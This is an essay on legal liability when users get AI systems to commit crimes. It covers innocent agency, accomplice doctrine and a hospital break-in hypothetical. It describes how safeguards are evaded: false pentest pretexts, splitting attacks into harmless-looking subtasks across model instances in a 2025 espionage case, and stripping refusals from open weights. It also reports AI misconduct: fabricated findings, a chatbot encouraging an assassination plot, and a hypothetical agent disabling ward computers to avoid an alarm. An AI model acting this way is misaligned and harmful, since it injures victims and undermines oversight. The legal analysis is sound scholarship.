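# Who answers when a user induces an AI system to do harm: innocent agency, accomplice liability and the developer

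## Users, developers and the legal terms

When a person gets an AI system to help with a crime, the user and the developer (the company that trained the model) may both have to answer for it. The user wanted the crime, and their guilt is usually easier to establish. The developer did not want it and probably spent money trying to prevent it, but it built the system that helped, and it is often the only party able to compensate anyone harmed. Courts in the United States and in England and Wales have few rules written for this situation, but they have older rules about people who commit crimes through others, people who help criminals, careless businesses and defective products. These rules do not all divide responsibility between user and developer in the same way.

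### How a model comes to refuse

A general-purpose AI model learns both useful and harmful knowledge from the text and other data it is trained on. For example, a model that can find and fix security flaws in a company's network has learned most of what it takes to break into one. Developers therefore add measures against misuse, collectively called safeguards.

Some safeguards are trained into the model itself. After the initial training, developers use human feedback to train the model towards the kinds of answers people rate highly, which can include refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, also describes adversarial training, in which developers construct inputs meant to make a model misbehave and then train it to handle them properly. The resulting refusals are learned tendencies rather than rules written in code, and the model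 generally retains the knowledge it declines to use.

Other safeguards operate outside the model. Filters check what users type and what the model produces. The developer can close accounts that monitoring flags for signs of malicious use. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision. The company running an agent can also confine it to a closed environment or require a human to approve certain actions.

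All of this makes an agent somewhat less useful. Hospitals hire security firms to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, so an agent that refused every request to probe a network would be of no use to the people who defend them. A security firm's request may be worded exactly like a criminal's.

A jailbreak is any input or manipulation by which a user gets a model to do something its safeguards should have made it refuse. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word only for prompts, but here it also covers tampering with the model itself.) Misuse robustness is how well safeguards hold against a user who is trying to defeat them. It is always a matter of degree, because developers patch the jailbreaks they learn of and attackers find new ones. Some harmful help involves no jailbreak. If the user asks openly and the model complies, the safeguard was missing or failed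 by itself.

### Hosted and downloadable models

A developer's options for dealing with a bad user depend mostly on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on machines under the developer's control, and people reach it through an app or through a connection that lets their own software send it requests. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that the developer can therefore update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can see who is using it for what. Records of that use may exist and software may scan them, but no employee follows millions of conversations as they happen. The difference between what a company could look up and what anyone there actually knows matters when a prosecutor has to prove knowledge of a particular crime.

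With a downloadable model, often called "open-weight", the developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work. Anyone with enough computing power can copy, run and alter them without an account, and the developer has no logs of what they do. The developer's own filters and monitoring run on its servers, so they don't cover these copies, and a user with some skill can also remove the refusals trained into the model. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies already in circulation remain, and the developer cannot force a fix on the people who hold them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies such a model for harmful purposes.

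Some arrangements fall between hosted and downloadable models. Some developers let customers train a hosted model further. Other firms run downloadable models on their own servers and sell access, so they keep the logs and can shut the model off. A company that offers users a model trained by somebody else is a deployer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, lists other parties in the supply chain, from the firm that prepares training data to the one that builds the model into a product.

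Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent works under two sets of instructions at once, the user's prompt and the developer's limits and standing instructions. This is true even when only a user and a developer are involved. A crowbar carries no instructions from its manufacturer about which doors it may open. This is one reason neither the law on tools nor the law on human helpers fits an agent well.

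### Acts, states of mind and accomplices

A crime normally requires both an act, such as entering a computer system without permission, and a mental element, which is the state of mind specified for the offence. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, an influential model statute, recognises four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates them with a patron holding a glass at a crowded rooftop restaurant. He acts purposely if he throws the glass at a rival fan in the street, hoping to hit him. He acts knowingly if he drops it on the crowd, practically certain that it will hit somebody, though that is not his main aim. He acts recklessly if he stands it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will fall on someone. He acts negligently if he puts it in the same spot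 without thinking of the danger, though a reasonable person would have.

A software company can have any of the four mental states. One that built an agent so that its customers could rob hospitals would act with purpose. If its staff watched a break-in on their screens and let it continue, they would have knowledge. Executives who release a model despite test results that show a serious risk of such break-ins may be reckless, and executives who never test at all may be negligent. Awareness of a risk is not enough for recklessness. Justice Elena Kagan described recklessness in a 2021 opinion as conscious disregard of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", in gross deviation from accepted standards, as summarised in the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021). Every developer of a capable model knows that some people will misuse it, so the argument will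 be about whether running that risk was justified.

The scale is only a guide, because legal systems define mental elements differently. American federal statutes have no uniform set of them, and courts sometimes borrow the Model Penal Code's terms to interpret those statutes. Under English law, a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it. Continental systems, including Germany's, define intention more broadly. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, counts *dolus eventualis* as intention, where the offender can foresee the harm as a likely result and goes ahead regardless. A German court can therefore treat as intentional some conduct that an American court would call reckless. If a person deliberately avoids confirming a fact they believe is probably true, many courts treat this wilful blindness as knowledge. A small class of strict liability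 offences requires no mental element.

A company has no mind of its own. The Law Commission explains that prosecutors in England therefore generally have to attribute a human being's conduct and state of mind to the company, unless a statute makes it liable for an associated person's offence.

The person who commits an offence is the principal. Someone who helps, encourages or procures it is an accessory, or accomplice. Procuring an offence means deliberately bringing it about. English and American law both allow a court to convict an accessory of the offence itself. Even a tiny amount of help can be enough. Krook cites a 1997 English appeal, *R v Giannetto*, for the proposition that if a man tells a husband he is going to kill the husband's wife, and the husband answers "oh goody", the husband has done enough to be an accessory. The main limit on accessory liability is the mental element.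 *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for practising lawyers, states the usual American rule that aiding and abetting requires an intentional act of help, done with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed.

An accessory's liability is derivative, meaning it depends on a wrong committed by someone else. The police need not have caught that person, but there must have been an offence for the accessory to assist.

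The terms "principal" and "agent" can mislead here. In ordinary commercial law, a principal is the client on whose behalf an agent acts, a meaning unrelated to the principal of a crime. An AI agent is not an agent in the commercial sense, because such an agent must be a person.

### Suing for damages

The state prosecutes a crime and punishes the offender. A tort is a private wrong for which the injured person sues, usually for money. The same event can be both a crime and a tort. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while someone suing need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. Tort law often requires less fault as well. In negligence, the tort that matters most here, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. Good intentions do not excuse the defendant. Tort law also has its own form of accomplice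 liability and separate rules for defective products.

Causation has two stages. The claimant first shows that the harm would not have happened but for what the defendant did. The court then considers whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, and whether a later act by another person, called an intervening act, broke the causal link. A developer whose model was misused by a criminal can argue that the crime was an intervening act. The claimant can reply that the crime was exactly what the safeguards were meant to prevent.

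### Why nobody can charge or sue the AI system

Only a legal person can be a defendant. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies, because the law has chosen to recognise them. The Law Commission states that AI systems have no separate legal personality and that nobody can sue or prosecute them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers, took the same view of English private law in July 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's further conclusion that, as a result, no one is vicariously liable for an AI system's acts as such. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs, and it requires a wrongdoer who is a person. An employer is still liable when an employee uses AI negligently.

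Several American states have legislated that AI is not a legal person. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on such bills, counts proposals in twelve states since 2022 and four that have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Tennessee law, listed by the bill tracker FastDemocracy, was added to the state code in April 2026 and provides that "person" does not include artificial intelligence, software or any type of machine. Critics call these statutes premature and too categorical, and object mainly to settling the question permanently (see, for example, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026).

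Criminal lawyers have a deeper objection to punishing an AI system than the wording of a code. Sachoulidou argues that an act, in the sense that matters for punishment, comes from self-reflection and free will, and that an AI system has neither. The article relies partly on the premise that AI systems can perform only one or a few specific tasks, which is no longer true, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. Even a system that can do almost any office job has no liberty to lose, and someone else would pay its fine. The Law Commission raises legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option" but doesn't propose it.

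In 2021 a young Englishman, Jaswant Singh Chail, told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that it was impressed, and later told him he could do it. He entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, and police arrested him there. Krook thinks a human friend who had typed those replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Chail was the only defendant, and the judge did not focus on the liability of the company behind the app.

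The worry here is what lawyers call a liability gap, meaning harm for which no person is liable. The Law Commission is rightly careful about it. People already suffer plenty of harm for which nobody is liable, because nobody was at fault. A gap needs filling only if leaving it open defeats the purposes of imposing liability.

### The hospital example

The doctrines are easiest to compare on one set of facts. A user gets an AI coding agent to break into a hospital's network and copy patient records. He has no permission and knows it. The hospital spends heavily on repairs, and some patients find their medical histories for sale. That much stays fixed, and the way he gets the agent to do it varies:

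- A: He asks plainly, with no excuse or disguise, and the agent complies.
- B: He lies. He writes that the hospital has hired him to test its defences and has authorised the attack, and the agent goes ahead.
- C: The agent refuses, several times over. He keeps at it until a jailbreak works.
- D: He downloads a model's weights, strips out the safeguards and runs the agent on his own computer.

In A, B and C the developer itself hosts the agent, so there is no separate deployer. In D the user does the stripping himself. If he had obtained a version that a stranger had already stripped, the stranger would be another possible accomplice.

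The user is about equally to blame in every case, though his lie in B and his persistence in C are good evidence that he knew what he was doing. The developer's position varies a great deal. In A its safeguards failed in the easiest possible case. In B the user's story was plausible, and nobody could have checked it from the text alone. In C the refusals show that the developer had taken care, but each one also left a record that this user was after something he shouldn't have, and the developer could have closed his account. In D the developer did not see the misuse and could not have stopped it at the time, so its relevant decision was the earlier one to publish the weights.

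The first question is who committed the offence. The AI agent accessed the hospital's network, not the user, but it cannot be guilty of anything. Criminal law has long dealt with people who act through an innocent agent, someone who does the deed without being guilty of it, but those agents were human. If the user is the principal, is the developer an accomplice when it supplied the means but did not want him to succeed? Was the developer careless, and does it matter that a criminal had to deceive or defeat its product first? The user may well be judgment-proof, meaning that he cannot pay what a court would award or that nobody can find him to sue. The hospital and its patients will then seek compensation from the developer or bear the loss themselves.

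## The user who commits a crime through an AI system

Many criminal lawyers would apply the doctrine of innocent agency to a user who commits a crime through an AI system. The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007) explains the doctrine with an example. A man asks a friend to deliver a package to somebody he hates. The friend doesn't know that it contains a bomb, and the bomb kills the person who opens the door. In English law the man is guilty of murder as a principal. He can't be an accomplice, because his friend hasn't committed a crime.

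### How innocent agency works

The court first asks whether the person who induced the act had the mental element of the offence. It then finds that the person who physically carried out the act is not guilty, and attributes her act to the person who induced it. He now has both the guilty mind and the guilty act, so the court can convict him as if he had done everything himself. In the hospital example, the user has the guilty mind, the AI agent breaks into the network, and the court would treat the break-in as the user's own act.

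A go-between can be innocent for several reasons. Under English law, children under ten and people who are legally insane can't commit crimes. Other people lack the mental element, often because somebody has lied to them, and others have a complete defence, such as duress.

The doctrine of innocent agency grew out of poisoning cases. Alldridge (1990), in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency*, goes back to *Saunders and Archer* (1575), in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, and later writers have described his wife as his innocent agent. In *Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and put it away, and her own young son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder. Both defendants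 were guilty even though the poison reached the victim by a route they had not arranged and, in *Saunders*, killed the wrong person.

Judges had a practical reason for this approach. An accessory's guilt depends on somebody else's offence, and for a long time English courts took this to mean that there could be no accessory without a guilty perpetrator. Traces of a rule that the principal had to be convicted first survived until 1826. A judge faced with a poisoner and an ignorant nurse therefore had to call the poisoner a principal or let her go. Alldridge thinks the doctrine is largely a product of that dilemma, and that the poisoning cases never needed it. The mother in *Michael* did something intending to kill, and the baby died of it, so ordinary causation is enough to make her a murderer even though someone else gave the baby the poison.

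Crimes that consist of doing something, rather than causing something, are harder cases. In *Cogan and Leak*, reported in 1976, Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have intercourse with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Cogan believed that she did. The Court of Appeal treated Cogan as not guilty of rape because of his belief, but it upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting rape. It added that prosecutors could have charged Leak as the principal, with Cogan as his innocent agent.

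Few people object to Leak's conviction, but many have criticized the reasoning behind it. To charge Leak as principal, prosecutors would have had to allege that he had intercourse with his wife without her consent. He had not done so, and in the 1970s the law did not treat such an act as rape if the husband and wife lived together. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, whom the Law Commission quotes, called this use of innocent agency a "violent wrench of the English language".

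Alldridge would have courts treat people like Leak as accessories to a wrongful act, even when the person who did it has a personal excuse. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, replied that innocent agency makes the instigator the perpetrator, not an accessory to something that isn't a crime. Williams's approach is easier to apply to AI systems. Cogan broke a rule that applied to him, though he had an excuse, but software has no legal duties to break, so there would be no wrongful act for the user to be an accessory to.

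### Procuring an offence

Procuring is the other method English courts have used to hold someone liable for an offence committed through another person. In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 1 of 1975)* the Court of Appeal considered a man who secretly adds alcohol to a friend's drink, after which the friend drives home over the legal limit. Driving with excess alcohol is an offence whether or not the driver knows what he has drunk. The driver is therefore guilty, and the man who spiked the drink is an accessory because he procured the offence.

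Procuring is easy to confuse with innocent agency. The drunk driver committed a crime, so the man who spiked his drink was an accessory to it, whereas the bomber was the principal because the friend with the parcel bomb committed no crime. Unlike someone who helps or encourages a crime, who can be guilty even if it would have happened anyway, a procurer must have caused it. Procuring requires no agreement, and the drunk driver didn't know he had an accomplice.

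Courts later stretched procuring to offences that require fault, in cases where the person who did the act had none. Leak, for example, was convicted because the court held that he had procured Cogan to commit rape, although Cogan was not guilty of it. The Law Commission accepts that this outcome may be satisfactory but regards it as a serious dilution of the principle that an accessory's guilt derives from somebody else's.

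Procuring doesn't suit the hospital example well. An AI agent cannot commit an offence, so the user has not procured one. A court might say that he procured the conduct that makes up the offence, as the court did in Leak's case, but it would then be treating the software's operations as the conduct of somebody other than the user.

These doctrines do apply easily when the AI system brings in human beings. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform on which AI agents hire people to run errands. Suppose the hospital user's agent hired a courier to plug a device into a computer at reception and told her it was a printer part. The courier would be a traditional innocent agent, and the user would be acting through her even though he had never spoken to her and the software had chosen her. If she guessed what the device was for and plugged it in anyway, she would be a principal and he would be her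 accessory.

### What the statutes require

American and German legislators have put innocent agency into statutes, and the wording matters when the go-between is a machine.

Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, a defendant with the mental element of an offence is accountable for another's conduct if he "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". A court that reads this literally cannot apply it to an AI agent, which is not a person. It is even harder to argue otherwise in a state like Tennessee, whose code now expressly excludes software from the definition of "person".

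Federal law is more accommodating. Section 2(b) of Title 18 (U.S. Code, *Principals*, 2011) covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if he or another person did it directly. It doesn't specify who or what has to do the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* explains that Congress added the provision in 1948 to remove any doubt about defendants who work through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". An instrumentality can be a thing, so a federal prosecutor could charge the hospital user under section 2(b) without taking a position on whether an AI system is more like a person or a tool.

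Section 25(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes as an offender anyone who commits an offence "themselves or through another". Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that German lawyers and legislators understand "another" to mean a human being, which excludes animals and companies. When a surgeon operates with an AI-driven machine, the surgeon is the only perpetrator. Australian common law seems less strict about companies, since Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* gives an airline that unknowingly carries a smuggler's drugs as an example of an innocent agent.

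German law also holds the person behind the crime responsible because he controls the other person's conduct, either by knowing something the other does not or by overpowering the other's will. Someone who sends an unwitting friend with a bomb has control through superior knowledge. Paying a willing burglar doesn't give this kind of control, so German law punishes the payer for incitement.

### Agent or tool

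*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three ways to assign criminal liability when an AI system is involved. One, perpetration-via-another, is innocent agency with the machine as the agent. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) explains the reasoning. If a man orders a child, a mentally incapable adult or a dog to attack somebody, the man is the perpetrator because the attacker lacks the capacity for a guilty mind. An AI program lacks that capacity too, so the perpetrator is whoever used it to commit the crime.

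That could be the programmer or the user. Hallevy's examples include a robot programmed to burn down a factory at night, when nobody is there, and one that attacks intruders on its owner's orders. In the hospital example the developer did not intend any break-in, so the model points to the user. (The developer may still be an accomplice, which is a separate matter.)

According to Kızılırmak, Hallevy compares an AI system to a screwdriver and treats what the screwdriver does as the act of the person holding it. He does not attribute a mind to the machine. If a system decides to commit an offence based on its own accumulated experience, he no longer considers it an innocent agent, and the model does not apply.

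An obvious objection to the screwdriver comparison is that someone who stabs a man with a screwdriver commits the crime himself, not through an innocent agent. Kızılırmak argues that the doctrine deals with a perpetrator who uses another person's actions by controlling that person's will, and that today's AI systems have no will to control and perform no acts in the criminal law's sense. Manipulating a model isn't the same as overpowering its will. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, makes the same objection about autonomous weapons. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers crimes committed through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", and several scholars would apply this to a weapon that selects its own targets. Coco replies that an AI system is actually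 an instrument, rather than something used "like an instrument".

The scholars who favour innocent agency also disagree about which systems it fits. Some would apply it only to simple systems that depend wholly on the person in control. Others think the machine would have to be much more like a human being, because the "another" in the doctrine is somebody who could have understood what was happening and refused. Kızılırmak finds it inconsistent to compare the machine to a child because it acts with some independence and also to call it a suitable instrument because it has hardly any.

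The objection seems right, at least for present law. Although an AI agent, unlike a screwdriver, chooses its own steps, criminal courts have never required a defendant to choose every step his instrument takes. In 1988 an American graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next across the early internet. He did not select each machine, but a federal appeal court upheld his conviction for accessing computers without authorisation, and it did not have to treat the program as his agent. The hospital user has more control over events than Morris had, since he at least chose the target.

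If this is correct, the hospital user is a direct perpetrator who used a sophisticated tool. Coco points out that the distinction rarely matters, because the human is a perpetrator on either view.

### Where the choice matters

This can matter, most simply when a statute requires the go-between to be a person. A prosecutor who charged the hospital user only under a provision modelled on section 2.06(2)(a) would needlessly let the defence argue that an AI system is not a person. The prosecutor can avoid that argument by charging him with the break-in as his own act.

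Whether the direct charge works depends on how the legislature defined the offence. Alldridge separates crimes of causing a result, such as murder and criminal damage, from crimes of performing some conduct, such as rape and theft. Crimes of result cause no difficulty. If a user's AI agent changed the settings on a drug pump and killed a patient, as the user intended, the user would have killed the patient, however many automated steps came between his instruction and the death.

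For crimes of conduct, liability depends on whether the verb in the offence is true of the defendant. Burglary in English law requires a person to enter a building as a trespasser. Alldridge asks whether a man enters if he stays outside and sends in a child, a trained monkey or a robot, and notes that it is uncertain whether a burglar can enter by means of an instrument. In *Pratt v Martin* (1911), the court held that a man who had sent his dog onto another person's land had not himself entered it. Alldridge takes this as support for the view that a man who sends a child or an animal into a building does not enter it either, though the two leading textbooks on theft at the time disagreed. A thief who sends in a robot therefore has an arguable defence to burglary, but he would still face a charge of theft for whatever the robot brought out.

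Computer crime is easier, partly because of good drafting. The main English offence, in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, applies to someone who "causes a computer to perform any function" in order to get access that he knows is unauthorised. The hospital user did that when he gave the agent its instructions, so he committed the offence directly and the agent's acts do not have to be attributed to him. The corresponding American statute applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. That wording seems to require a more personal act, but the Morris case suggests that courts will apply it to people who use autonomous software, and prosecutors can use section 2(b) if courts hesitate.

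Some offences can be committed only by a certain kind of person. The Law Commission gives the example of a bachelor who tricks an estranged husband into remarrying by persuading him that his wife is dead. The husband is not guilty of bigamy, because he reasonably believes that he is a widower. The bachelor should not be guilty as a principal either, even if the husband is called his innocent agent, because only a married person can commit bigamy.

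A similar problem could arise at the hospital if a statute made it a crime for staff to disclose patient records knowing that they had no authority to do so. If an outsider deceived a nurse into sending him the records, the nurse would not be guilty, but a court could follow *Cogan and Leak* and convict the outsider of procuring what she did. If the hospital had replaced the nurse with an AI system and he deceived that instead, nobody would have done what the statute prohibits, even innocently, because neither he nor the software is a member of staff. Prosecutors would have to use a different offence. Section 2(b) reduces this problem in federal law, because it covers acts that would be an offence if the defendant "or another" performed them. The Law Commission recommended a statutory form of innocent agency that would likewise apply even if the defendant lacked the status that the offence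 requires.

The label can also affect whether the user's guilty mind and guilty act coincide, as they normally must. Alldridge gives the example of Fagin, the gang leader in *Oliver Twist* who sends small boys out to steal handkerchiefs. If Fagin is the principal and the boys' acts are his, he steals when a boy's hand goes into a pocket, and he may be asleep at the time. The same problem arises when a user starts an AI agent in the evening and sleeps while it works through the night. Treating the agent as a tool removes most of the difficulty, because the user's act is then starting the agent, and he had the intention when he did so. It is harder to say what happens if the agent later does something he didn't have in mind, and that question belongs with the cases in which an AI system exceeds its instructions.

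### A model that recognises the crime, and one that is deceived

The variants of the hospital example raise a difficult question about innocence for anyone who still prefers to treat an AI system as an innocent agent.

In variant A the user openly asks for a break-in and the agent complies. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so the log might contain a statement that the request is illegal. If the user had hired a human hacker who wrote such a statement and then went ahead, she would be guilty as the principal and the user would be her accessory. On one well-known view of causation that Alldridge discusses, her decision would also break the causal chain between the user's request and the break-in, because she acted freely and knew all the relevant facts.

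This should not be carried over to the model. If recognising the crime made the model "not innocent", innocent agency would no longer apply. Accessory liability would not apply either, because the model can't be guilty of an offence. The user would then have a stronger defence the more obviously criminal the request was.

Those who want to keep the doctrine of innocent agency can draw on the Law Commission's examples. In one, a man gives a loaded gun to a nine-year-old, knowing that the child wants to hurt somebody, and the child shoots. The child understood what he was doing and wanted to do it. He is innocent only because he is nine, and the Commission's view is that the man should not escape liability. A model would be innocent in the same way, because the law does not hold it responsible for anything, whatever its reasoning contains.

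The comparison with young children is imperfect. The law excuses children because they are immature, which is temporary. An AI model is immune because only persons can be defendants, and it may have more information about computer crime than the user does. As systems become more capable, they look more like the "another" that innocent agency requires, but also less innocent. Treating the model as a tool avoids this problem because no one then has to decide whether it is innocent.

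Variant B looks much more like the traditional cases. The user writes that the hospital has hired him to test its defences. The Law Commission gives an almost identical example, in which a man asks somebody to collect an item from a house and falsely tells her that the owner has agreed. She believes him, so she does not commit burglary when she goes in and takes it. A human security tester who believed the hospital user's story would be innocent for the same reason, and the user would be the principal. In German legal terms, he would control the tester through his superior knowledge.

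With an AI agent, the user is equally guilty in variants A and B, and under the same provision. His lie in variant B matters mainly as evidence, since people do not usually invent an authorisation unless they know they need one. In variant A the prosecution has to prove that knowledge some other way, though this should not be hard when a stranger is asking for patient records.

The user's guilt is also unchanged in variants C and D. In C he gets past several refusals. A person who gave in to similar pressure might be a guilty accomplice or have a defence of duress, depending on how severe the pressure was, but a court does not have to decide between the two for software. In D he removes the safeguards himself and runs the agent on his own machine, which is about as close as an AI crime can get to using an ordinary tool.

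### The espionage campaign of 2025

A real case of large-scale deception came to light in November 2025. In mid-September, the AI company Anthropic had noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

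The operators used two methods to get past Claude's training to refuse such work. They told the model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing, which is the story in variant B. They also built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of the model. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and no instance received an account of the whole operation.

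People have long used ignorant helpers in this way. Alldridge also describes an English case of 1665 in which a woman gave one of her daughters a poisonous powder, supposedly for her estranged husband's cold, and a different daughter administered it. The court convicted the mother and held both daughters blameless. In the 2025 campaign the helpers were copies of a single program, and at the busiest times they made thousands of requests, often several a second.

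Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence it describes, the AI spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the system it had entered. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the AI spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes on the task.

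A criminal court would care more about what the humans did in those minutes than about the percentages. They chose the targets and approved the move from scanning a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further in, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. Each decision is evidence of intention and came just before the act it authorised. A prosecutor who had one of these operators in court could easily show that he was a principal. Finding him and bringing him there would be much harder, particularly if he worked for a foreign government.

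All this evidence comes from Anthropic's own investigation. The company could see how the group used Claude but little of what else the group did, and its report doesn't name any individual. The report also includes unflattering details about Claude. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The deception worked long enough for the campaign to start, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations.

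The operators' approvals make criminal intent easy to establish in this case, but a future group could design its operation without them. A user who gives one broad instruction in the morning and looks at the results in the evening leaves far less evidence of what he intended at each stage.

### Reading the agent's behaviour as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way to handle cases in which the human instruction is vague and the AI system works out the details. They worry that the system's independence will shield everyone involved. The user can say that he never asked for the harmful step, the developer can say that it built a general-purpose product, and the system cannot be a defendant. Their proposal draws on innocent agency, the law on corporate crime and the law on liability for other people's wrongs. As in innocent agency, they treat the system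 as something that can carry out the act without being guilty of it, and they look for the guilty people behind it.

They call the approach a "permeable legal fiction". The court examines the system almost as if it were an agent with aims and foresight, but only in order to see through it to the people who built, configured and used it. Three observable features serve as proxies for the things a court would normally look for in a human defendant:

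- Goal-directedness, meaning what the system was working towards, stands in for intent.
- Predictive processing, meaning what outcomes the system modelled in advance, stands in for foresight.
- Safety architecture, meaning the limits and checks built into the system, stands in for the standard of care.

The court then draws a graph of who and what influenced whom, including other AI systems, and uses it to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

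In the hospital example, the agent's logs might show that it went straight for the patient database, ignored everything a security tester would normally examine, and planned around an alarm it anticipated. They would also show which safeguards were active and whether any responded. A prosecutor would want these records. The suggestion that courts should study them systematically is a good one.

It is less clear that the agent's goals and predictions can stand in for a human mental element. In variant B the agent's apparent goal is to help a hospital test its defences, because the user said that was the task. A court that treated this goal as a proxy for his intent would conclude that he meant well. The proxy is least reliable when a user has deliberately deceived the system, which is also when he is most clearly guilty. Predictions are also unreliable, since a model may have predicted a consequence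 the user never considered. The mental element concerns what the defendant intended or foresaw, and records of the machine's processing help establish that only if something connects them to him, such as a prompt he wrote or a warning he read.

Mukherjee and Chang present their framework as a way to organise evidence, and if it is used that way, the objection is manageable. A court can compare the goal in the logs with the instructions that produced it, and in variant B the comparison would expose the lie. The safety features are more useful as evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care than as evidence about the user. The framework's five case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, where liability often depends less on what one person was thinking. When a user tells an agent to rob a hospital, his own words will usually be the best evidence of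 what he wanted.

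## When the AI system does more than it was asked, or refuses

The hospital user asked for patient records. Suppose his agent copies them and also shuts down the computers on one ward, because a monitoring program there was about to raise the alarm. For several hours the nurses can't see their patients' drug charts. The user is still guilty of the break-in, but his instructions help his defence on the more serious harm, because they show that he asked only for the records.

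Courts have faced this problem in crimes committed by groups. Simester and Stark (2025), in *Overwhelming Supervening Acts*, describe it as a move from crime A to crime B, in which one person helps with crime A and the person he is helping commits crime B. Courts have at different times asked whether the helper should have foreseen crime B, did foresee it, or intended to help with it.

### Harm the user should have foreseen

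The broadest test is the American rule on natural and probable consequences. If someone intentionally helps with a theft and the thief then commits a murder, the helper is guilty of both crimes, provided the murder was reasonably foreseeable. Some federal courts apply this rule. The Model Penal Code omits it, and critics usually object that the rule makes people guilty of intentional crimes for what amounts to carelessness.

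Hallevy named the second of his three models of AI liability after this rule. Kingston illustrates it with a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory that classified a worker as a threat to its task and pushed him into a machine, killing him. Abbott and Sarch (2019) write in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* that Hallevy had two situations in mind. In the first, a programmer or user is careless but intends no crime. In the second, he sets out to commit one offence through the AI system, which departs from the plan and commits another. The hospital user is in the second situation.

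The rule doesn't fit the user well. It extends an accomplice's guilt, so it presupposes a perpetrator whom the user helped, and here there is only software. Abbott and Sarch call Hallevy's label odd for much the same reason, and they deal with both situations through ordinary fault. A user who foresaw a substantial and unjustified risk of death could be guilty of reckless homicide. If he should have foreseen the risk but didn't, a lesser homicide offence would apply. This approach is better because the seriousness of the conviction depends on how much the user was at fault.

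### What he foresaw and what he intended

For about thirty years English law used an actual foresight test. Under *Chan Wing-siu*, an appeal from Hong Kong reported in 1985, a person who joined in crime A was also guilty of crime B if he had foreseen that his partner might commit it. The UK Supreme Court overruled that test in *R v Jogee* (2016). Jogee had stood outside a house in Leicester, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement, while his friend Hirsi confronted a man inside and stabbed him to death. The trial judge had let the jury consider murder on the basis that Jogee realised Hirsi might use a knife to cause serious injury.

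The Supreme Court held that foresight is only evidence of intention, and that an accessory must intend to help or encourage the principal's crime. One of its reasons was that *Chan Wing-siu* had set a lower mental threshold for an accessory than for the killer, which the court found odd. A second jury later convicted Jogee of manslaughter instead of murder.

Krook still relies on *Chan Wing-siu* to argue that a user whose AI agent commits a larger crime of the same kind is liable if he foresaw it as a possible outcome. Since *Jogee*, a jury in England can consider that foresight but cannot treat it as sufficient for liability.

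Intention can be conditional, however. The Supreme Court gave the example of armed bank robbers who hope not to use their guns but intend to use them if they meet resistance. If the hospital user had written "don't let anything stop you" after an alarm had made an earlier run fail, a jury could infer that he intended the agent to disable whatever got in its way. That inference would be very hard to draw if he had written "copy the records and change nothing". Simester and Stark doubt that the court's remarks on conditional intention were coherent, and warn that on some readings the law would differ little in practice from the rule the court had just abolished. That danger is greater with AI agents, because almost everyone who uses one knows that it may do something unexpected.

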